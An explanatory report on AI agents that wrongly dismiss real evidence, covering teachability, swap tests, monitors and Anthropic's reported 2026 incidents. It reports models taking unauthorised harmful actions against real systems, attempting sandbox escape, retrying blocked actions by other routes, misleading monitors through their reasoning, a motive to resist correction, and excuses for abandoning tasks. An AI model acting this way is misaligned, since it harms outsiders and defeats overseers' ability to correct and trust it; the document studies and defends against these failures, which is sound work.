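Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose that the definition of safety should include how an agent responds to correction. Their position paper concerns agents that can modify their own learning process. They call such an agent "teachable" if, after any changes it is permitted to make to itself, it can still take in new human information and use it in its beliefs and decisions. They require a safe agent to be both teachable and well behaved, although the paper's title suggests that teachability should replace good behaviour as the criterion for safety.

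The case for adding this requirement is that an agent can behave well while becoming harder to correct. For example, the parked robot's filter with a drift variance of zero would pass any accuracy test until somebody moved the robot.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also argue that an agent may have a motive to become less teachable. If it expects human feedback to interfere with its current goal, it can pursue that goal better by giving the feedback less weight. A robot in the off-switch game is in the same position when it is certain of its plan and doubts the human's judgement.

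Their experiment provides little support for the central claim. They trained one version of a small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same correction. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction raised accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second, but the stated spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points, several times larger than the difference between the gains. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment did not test that claim, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

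The definition also leaves open which corrections an agent should accept. An agent that anyone can teach is vulnerable to forged instructions and to its operators' honest mistakes. An agent that believed every document would count as highly responsive, but it would also pay forged invoices. Safety therefore depends on whether the agent responds more strongly to true corrections than to false ones, which is harder to measure than whether it responds at all.

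Teachability is also less separate from behaviour than the paper's title implies. Most of the audits the paper proposes apply a correction and measure what changes, much like a swap test with a period of learning in between. The paper also proposes a check that rejects any self-modification that would make the agent too hard to correct. The paper acknowledges that this works only if the agent cannot rewrite the check, which is the same problem Carey found with the shutdown module.

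## How can wrongful rejection be detected and prevented?

An agent that ignores its inputs behaves normally as long as its expectations are right, so a tester who only watches it work may never notice. The tester has to change an input and measure how much the agent's behavior changes.

### Running a swap test

A swap test usually starts from a recorded run:

1. Choose one decision and one observation that ought to affect it. Write down how a competent agent would act on each version of the observation.
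2. Copy the recording several times and keep one copy unchanged. In the others, remove the observation, replace it with another plausible one, or replace it with one that contradicts what the agent expects.
3. Make a control copy with a change that should not matter, such as different wording with the same meaning.
4. Restart the agent many times from the same point in every copy, and count how often it takes each action.
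5. Compare the change in its behaviour with the change a competent agent would show:

response = change in the agent's action rate / change in a competent agent's action rate

Suppose the corridor robot brakes in 10% of replays when the reading is 10 metres and in 30% when it is 2 metres. A competent robot would go from 0% to 100%, so the response is 0.2 (an increase of 20 percentage points divided by an increase of 100). A response of 0 means the observation had no influence, and a response above 1 means the agent overreacted. If the control copy also changes the agent's behaviour, the agent may be reacting to the editing rather than the evidence.

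A test with too few replays can miss a real effect. If an agent takes an action in 50% of replays of one version and 25% of replays of another, a tester needs about 55 replays of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 replays of each.

Deciding what a competent agent would do is often the hardest step. If the tester knows how often the sensor errs and how harmful each mistake would be, they can work out the answer using Bayes' rule and the expected loss. Otherwise they need to rely on experts, preferably ones who have not seen what the agent did.

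When the response is too small, further tests can narrow down the cause.

| What the tester does | What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a small change, then a large one | Only the small change has an effect | Discarding |
| Repeats the same observation many times | The action gradually changes | Discounting |
| Asks what the observation shows | The agent calls it a fault, a trick or a simulation | Explaining away |
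| Tries changes of every size, with repetition | Nothing happens, and no rule marked the input as invalid | Neglect |

These signs can mislead. A gate that widens with time, for example, also gives way to repetition, although it does so suddenly.

Anthropic's replays of the 2026 incidents were swap tests of this kind, and the company lists several weaknesses in them. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the tool outputs. The recorded run already contained harmful actions, which may have made the tested model more likely to continue. Language models also classified most of the results, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a classifier that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

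### Judging the evidence without the context

A tester can also compare how an agent reads an observation during a task with how a fresh copy reads it alone. This comparison exposed Mythos 5's bias, but it mixed two influences, because the original run had both a false briefing and a long record of its own reasoning. Three versions would separate them:

- the observation alone
- the observation with the original instructions
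- the observation with the instructions and the agent's own earlier reasoning

The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of the instructions, which may be legitimate reasons for doubt. Any further difference in the last version measures the effect of the agent's own text.

The wording of the question also affects what is measured. An agent's answer to "Is this system real?" should depend on its prior. Asking "How much more likely is this output on a real system than in a simulation?" instead elicits the likelihood ratio, which should usually stay the same whatever the agent believed beforehand. If the agent's estimate of that ratio drifts as the transcript grows, the context has changed how it reads evidence. The ratio should sometimes change, for instance when the instructions reveal that the simulation copies real security certificates.

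An engineer can make a similar comparison in a robot by running a second filter on the same raw readings and restarting it every few seconds without a prior. After ten readings from the parked robot's beacons, the restarted filter has a typical error of about 32 centimetres. If somebody moves the robot 10 metres, the two filters' position estimates will clearly differ within about a second of the next restart, even if the main filter's gate is rejecting all the beacon readings.

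However, a fresh copy shares any biases the original learned in training. If training leads a model to treat any date in 2026 as fake, it will do so with or without the transcript, and the comparison will not reveal the bias. Some evidence also makes sense only in sequence. A reading of 2 metres looks normal by itself, but it suggests a stuck sensor if it stays the same while the robot advances.

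### Recording what the agent rejects

An estimator's log should record each reading, its predicted value, the weight it received, and the rule that removed it, if any. This makes rejection visible during operation and lets software raise an alarm when too many readings go unused.

A healthy filter with a gate of three standard deviations discards 0.27% of valid readings, or about 1.6 a minute at ten readings a second. If the errors are independent, three discards in a row will happen by chance about six times a year, and four in a row about once in 60 years. An alarm triggered by four discards in a row would sound 0.4 seconds after somebody moved the parked robot 10 metres, whereas the lockout could last 100 seconds. Real errors often cluster, so an engineer would have to set the limit from recorded data.

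Another check is whether the discarded readings all fall on the same side of the prediction. Random errors fall on both sides, but if the robot has moved, the readings all fall on one side. A constant sensor fault has the same effect, so the alarm can show that something has changed but not what.

The average difference between readings and predictions can reveal discounting. Counting discarded readings cannot, because a filter that gives every reading a tiny weight discards none. For the parked robot, the average should stay within about 30 centimetres of zero over 100 readings, and after the move it would be close to 10 metres. Both checks may miss neglect, since a network that maps images directly to movements makes no prediction to compare with the image.

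Software could count how often a language-model agent says that what it sees is simulated. In ordinary use, where the operator knows that the surroundings are real, even one such remark is a mistake worth investigating. A high count would be expected and harmless if the agent were actually in a simulated exercise.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads its monitor

Many developers use a second program to watch the agent. Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor consists mainly of a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. Another, called auto mode, checks each action before it runs.

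| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript afterwards, including the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the model's own remarks about harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 7% | Would have blocked 55% |

The monitor that read the model's reasoning would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that nothing was real led it to classify the actions as permissible. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions. The agent and its monitor shared a fault, like the two laser scanners that both fail to detect the same plastic crate.

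Removing the reasoning does not always work. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have detected nothing without the model's own remark about the harm. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm, but this would roughly double the computation and produce more false alarms.

Blocking monitors did better on Mythos 5. The monitors Anthropic had recently built to stop agents leaving their test environment caught the behaviour reliably. In a few replays with auto mode, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Auto mode refers the matter to the user after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be blocked would be 29% for Mythos 5 and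 about 1 in 2,900 for the research model, whose attack looked much like a normal exercise.

Blocking also has drawbacks. Anthropic's filters for dangerous hacking requests flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, including many before the model had reached the internet, so such safeguards were off during these tests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm its users with alarms or miss serious failures.

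### Adding independent sensors

A sensor of a different kind can expose an error that the others share, but only if the agent has a sensible rule for handling disagreement. Suppose the corridor robot has three sensors, each with an independent 1% chance of a false short reading. If it brakes whenever any of them reports an obstacle, it will stop unnecessarily in about 3% of checks. If it brakes only when at least two report an obstacle, that falls to about 0.03%, but it will hit the plastic crate that only its sonar can detect. As a compromise, the robot could slow down and check again when only one sensor reports an obstacle.

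A person can serve as the independent sensor. UK AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of its hacking exercise, across several models. The worst attempt failed because the software developer it was meant to deceive refused the malicious code. The developer's judgment did not depend on the agent's reasoning about its surroundings.

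### Training with missing or false inputs

To stop a network from relying on a shortcut, trainers can randomly remove or alter the cue that the shortcut uses, but the network learns different things from each change.

In the car example, copying the previous action matches the driver in 95% of frames, while a policy that uses the road matches 94%. If the trainers blank out the previous action in some frames, the network can detect when it is missing, learn to use the road in those frames, and keep copying in the others. This training doesn't favour using the road when the previous action is available, because copying still matches the driver more often.

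If the trainers instead replace the previous action with a random one in a fraction d of frames, the network cannot tell which frames are affected. Copying then matches the driver this often:

0.95 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × d = 0.95 − 0.45d

Once d exceeds about 2.2%, copying is less accurate than using the road. If the two cues' errors are independent, the network then does best by following the road whenever the cues disagree. Training on altered passages had a similar effect on Longpre and colleagues' question-answering models, which almost stopped repeating stored answers.

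Scrambling the car's last action during training makes the network somewhat less accurate in ordinary conditions. The last action is a useful guide in real driving, but the network has learned to rely on it less, so it will sometimes fail to use good information. The trainers also have to know which cue the network is wrongly relying on.

### Predicting before looking

Another remedy is to make the agent compare what it expects with what it observes. Wang and colleagues' estimate, verify and update method does this with some success. To make the estimate a genuine prediction, software could withhold the observation until the model has committed to an answer, though this would require an extra call to the model at every step.

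An agent can still notice a mismatch and explain it away. This is harder if it has stated in advance which results would count as evidence that its surroundings are real. When questioned, the research model sometimes conceded that it had held signs of reality to an impossibly high standard while accepting signs of a simulation at face value. If it had set its standard before the tests, the inconsistency would at least have been obvious to anyone reading the transcript.

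### Telling the agent the truth

All four models in Anthropic's incidents started with a false briefing, so an obvious precaution is to give a true one. The best evidence on briefings comes from *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The two Anthropic researchers gave Claude models routine maintenance tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. Each sandbox had a deliberate flaw, and something useful for the task was outside the sandbox.

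The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions. Among other things, the rules barred agents from using credentials unrelated to the task and required them to stop and report if the task needed access they lacked. These additions cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that, with the rules in place, the newest models still reached outside in about 2% of cases or fewer, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter.

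These tests measure whether a model respects a boundary, not whether it believes its observations. The description and the rules were given together, so the improvement may owe more to the rules. An agent can know that the internet is real without knowing which parts of it are off limits. In the UK exercise, the testers did not instruct the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

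Operators can also be mistaken about their own systems, as Anthropic was about the internet connection. A safer briefing would describe the intended set-up and include instructions in case the actual set-up differs, for example to treat any outside system as real and report the fault.

### Stopping when too much goes unused

When an agent rejects much of its input, either its sensors are faulty or its estimate of the world is wrong. It may be unable to tell which, but it can respond anyway. The corridor robot could slow down after discarding four readings in a row, by which time it would have travelled only 40 centimetres. If it kept discarding readings, it could stop and call for help.

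An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its computers have to hand control to the pilots, who then need to know which measurements the computers rejected and why. The messages on Air France 447 did not include this information. Partnership on AI suggests basing the strength of such controls on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and how much the agent can do. An agent that deletes records or sends money should hand over control sooner than one that drafts a schedule.

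A language-model agent also needs a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could use a command to end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment made it impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The model quit in 100% of replays within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. When the replays began later, when the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit in only 40% within ten turns. An exit therefore seems to work best before the agent starts looking for another way forward. The exit command also has to work, unlike the one that the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times.

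Reporting flaws is a milder alternative. Infobae reports that in the sandbox tests, giving agents a tool to report flaws to the people in charge lowered the rate at which they reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points.

Agents that are allowed to reject a task may do so too readily. Among the training episodes of Mythos 5 that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved an excuse for giving up, such as declaring a difficult task impossible. Agents can offer such excuses as reasons, so requiring them to explain a rejection helps only if somebody checks the explanation.

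### Which measures make an agent easier to fool?

Any measure that gives an input more influence also does so when the input is false. This is true of a wider gate, a rule that lets any one sensor trigger the brakes, and training that favours documents over memory. The models that learned from altered passages, for instance, were learning to repeat false statements. Training on a mixture of true and false documents, with clues to which are true, would prepare models better for real use.

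Relying more on briefings has the same drawback, since a model that always accepts its briefings will also accept mistaken ones. Requiring independent sensors to agree reduces wrongful acceptance, but makes the system more likely to miss something that only one of them can detect.

Logging and swap tests don't change the agent's beliefs, so they don't directly affect either error. A fallback also adds little risk of either error, because the agent can slow down in response to a reading without believing it. But an attacker can use the fallback to stop the agent. Someone who dazzles the robot's laser can make it wait in the corridor, though this is usually better than making it crash.

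### Do newer models do better?

Anthropic had an automated tester build simulations of the incidents to see whether later models would repeat them. In one scenario, models were given a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted limits. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second scenario, models were given ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing the sandbox.

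| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than a step in steady progress. Anthropic warns against finer rankings of the models because the results depend on details of the automated tester.

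Replays of the real incidents also gave uneven results. When the replay started where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back on the next turn every time and Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But when it started where the research model turned to neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Researchers later continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most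 biased. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored about 4.1. This is direct evidence that the training helps in simulated tests, but it comes from comparing only two versions of one model.

Simulated tests are weak evidence about this particular fault. In every run with severe harm, the model had said that something about its situation was fake, and it was right. The rate of harm is therefore a product:

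rate of harm = P(calls it fake) × P(acts harmfully | calls it fake)

Suppose a model calls the test fake in 60% of runs and then acts harmfully in half of those. The test will show harmful behavior in 30% of runs. On the real internet, the same tendency would produce harm in 5% of runs if the model mistook the internet for a fake 10% of the time, and in 45% if it did so 90% of the time. The test cannot show which figure is closer to the real rate, because how often the model calls the test fake depends on how convincing the simulation is.

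Suspecting a test can also make a model look better than it is. In the sandbox tests, the four newest models misused what they found outside the sandbox in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. But Clubic reports that those four also said they suspected they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. O'Rahilly and Kaviani could not determine whether the models held back because of this suspicion or their training. In the hacking exercise, believing that the situation was fake seemed to make harm more likely, so the same belief may distort different tests in opposite directions.

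A better test would use real systems that the testers own, connected to the real internet, so that a model would be wrong to call them simulated. This test would still miss some faults. Opus 4.7, for example, assumed that a real company had agreed to take part, and in this test that assumption would be correct because the testers own the systems.

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but outsiders may soon be able to check more of them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments, including assessments of incidents, without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.
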